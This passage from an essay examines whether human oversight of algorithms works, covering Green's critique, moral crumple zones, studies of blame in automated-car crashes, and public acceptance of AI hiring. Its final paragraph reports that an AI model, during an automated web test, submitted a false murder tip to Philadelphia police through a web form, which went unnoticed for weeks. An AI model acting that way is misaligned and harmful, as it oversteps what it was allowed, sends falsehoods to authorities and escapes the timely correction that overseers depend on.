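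Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never change any. In his view, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to show a judge at all. The court avoided that question by relying on the promise of a human judge.

It is harder to say how often this happens. *Loomis* is a clear example, because the court's reasoning relied on judicial discretion. But Green doesn't measure how many agencies would have dropped a poor algorithm if they couldn't have promised human oversight, and some would surely have bought it anyway. The acceptance studies do support one step in his argument. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave about the same fairness rating to a procedure in which the official usually follows the algorithm as to one with no algorithm. An agency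 that automates could therefore recover most of the perceived fairness it loses, even if its officials do little work.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Green argues that oversight policies also move responsibility for mistakes from the people who choose and build a system to the employees who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

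Disciplining the investigators, who may well have been careless, leaves the same software in place, and the next investigator will also have to spot the rare correct match.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

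Elish's most detailed example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a gauge for another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about trouble with clogged filters for weeks and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error.

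Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they made bad decisions because the plant's designers and managers had given them bad information. A recruiter who has ten seconds per file and sees only a score is in a similar position.

Case studies can't show whether people generally blame the human too much. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested this with hypothetical crashes in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In each story, a car kills a pedestrian. One driver, either a human or a machine, steers while another watches and can take over. In some versions, the first driver steers correctly and the second wrongly intervenes. In others, the first driver makes a mistake and the second fails to correct it, which is the failure human oversight is supposed to prevent.

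When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale in the first two studies. In the table, blame for the machine combines ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

| Who was driving when both failed | Study | Blame for the machine |
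|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, second machine monitors | 1 | 68.0 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 1 | 57.2 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 1 | 53.4 |
| Machine drives alone | 2 | 75.6 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 2 | 59.5 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 2 | 48.5 |

In the second study, participants blamed the machine 16 points less, or about a fifth less, for driving into a pedestrian when a human was monitoring it, even though the machine made the same mistake. Lower expectations of the machine don't seem to explain the difference, because participants in an earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent.

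People blamed the human more than the machine in every study, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap was 11 points in the fourth study and only 2.6 points in the fifth and largest study, which had 2,000 participants. It was also small, at 3.6 points, when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Later research suggests that people still assign some blame to machines and their makers. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because they seemed to have less control. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car drove itself than when a human drove. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service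 provision*, an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. So an organisation doesn't seem to avoid blame by removing the human, though it may be blamed somewhat less if it adds a human who fails to intervene.

If the car results carry over to hiring or welfare, which these studies didn't test, a token overseer would make the public more accepting of an organisation's AI beforehand and lead them to blame the organisation less after a failure. Awad and colleagues worry that juries might similarly be too lenient with the makers of faulty cars, leaving them with too little pressure to fix the faults. They suggest national safety laws may work better than lawsuits.

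### Oversight that someone has tested

Supporters of human oversight can reply that all this is an argument only against bad oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and tries to identify when oversight is effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions: tracking, which means that the system responds to the human's reasons, and tracing, which means that its behaviour leads back to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A recruiter who approves a thousand rankings and signs every letter would still fail the tracing condition if he couldn't explain the rankings.

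Green would let agencies rely on human oversight only after they prove that it works. Developers would first run laboratory tests of whether ordinary people can oversee the algorithm, then repeat the tests with the professionals who will use it. An agency would publish the results and its reasons for wanting the algorithm, and could adopt it only after public review and approval. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking whether they overrule it more often for one racial group.

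An employer could run a similar test fairly cheaply by slipping files with known right answers into the recruiter's queue, some with a wrong AI recommendation and some with a right one, and counting how many of each the recruiter changes. With about 100 wrong recommendations, the employer could estimate to within ten percentage points the share of errors the recruiter corrects. Finding files whose right answer is known would be the hard part.

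Green doubts that better training and design can fully solve the problem. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. That is harder than making the prediction themselves. Even a perfect overseer would correct only the system's mistakes. People who oppose police facial recognition because it expands surveillance would have more reason to object if every match were right.

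Green's proposal also conflicts with public opinion in some cases. When an algorithm is trustworthy and a decision needs little discretion, he would leave the decision mainly or entirely to the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Many people would still want a human involved, so an agency that follows the evidence would have to defend the less popular arrangement.

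### Acceptance for its own sake

A different reply is that public acceptance matters even if it is unrelated to errors. Many people would want to keep juries even if they accepted a study showing that judges convict fewer innocent defendants. Welfare offices and courts have power over people who can't go elsewhere, and those people can reasonably ask for a procedure they regard as legitimate, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

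This seems right for a patient accepting a higher risk for herself, but a majority of job seekers can't so easily accept one for everyone else. If 1,000 qualified people apply, the recruiter who wrongly rejects 30% of them would turn away 200 more than the AI that wrongly rejects 10%. About half of job seekers would pick the AI in that comparison, so roughly 100 of those 200 people would have lost out under a system they didn't want. Letting applicants choose whether a human evaluates them would respect both groups better than imposing the majority's choice.

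To really consent, people also need an alternative and a fair idea of what they are agreeing to. Some job seekers doubt that AI hiring is legitimate but intend to apply anyway. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) warns that people who accept a decision, comply with it or fail to appeal can appear to have made a meaningful choice when they haven't. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, but the warning also applies to a job application. Ji also criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the AI and paying too little attention to whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

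By this standard, public acceptance can't make nominal oversight legitimate. People who accept a system because they think a recruiter reads their files haven't consented to one in which he only clicks "approve". The exception would be someone who only wanted a named person to complain to, because an inattentive recruiter can still be that person.

### Is the preference informed?

To make an informed choice about a human overseer, people would need to know roughly how often the overseer changes the AI's decisions and how often those changes are right. None of the experiments described so far gave participants either figure. Wang and colleagues gave error rates for whole hiring systems, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach said only that the official's decision would "usually" follow the algorithm. A conjoint experiment could ask participants to choose between a reviewer who corrects 40% of the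 AI's errors but overturns 5% of its right decisions and one who corrects 10% and overturns none. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, the final error rate would be 10.5% with the first reviewer and 9% with the second, though many people might choose the first.

Performance figures alone might not determine how people judge AI, because Bansak and Paulson's respondents rated a human's performance higher than an algorithm's even when the numbers were equally good. Opinions about AI can also shift when people learn nothing new about it. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered survey experiment by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination in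 public-sector hiring if AI selected candidates and if human recruiters did. Half answered about AI first and half about the recruiters first.

People were less concerned about discrimination by AI if they had just thought about discrimination by human recruiters, and more concerned about human recruiters if they had first thought about AI. Comparing the two made AI look better in both cases. A general tendency to rate whatever comes second higher or lower can't explain this, because concern about AI fell when AI came second, while concern about human recruiters rose when they did.

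The published summaries don't give the size of these effects, so they may be small. The comparison may also have reminded people that human recruiters discriminate. But it gave them no information about whether any particular AI does, and changing the order of two questions doesn't make hiring fairer. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could talk about the failings of human recruiters instead of showing that a specific system is fair.

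The survey didn't ask about recruiters who use AI. People who have just thought about prejudiced recruiters might also find a human in the loop less reassuring, and a pollster who began with questions about AI errors might get the opposite result.

Nearly all of this research concerns one decision about one person, such as a loan or a diagnosis, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody watches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight assume a system that produces an output and a human who receives it. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) points out that the overseer of a personal agent is often the user rather than an expert. Even an AI company can be slow to notice what its agents do. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved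 murder during an automated test on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, 2026). The tip did little harm because it went to spam and never reached investigators, but no human overseer had stopped it.
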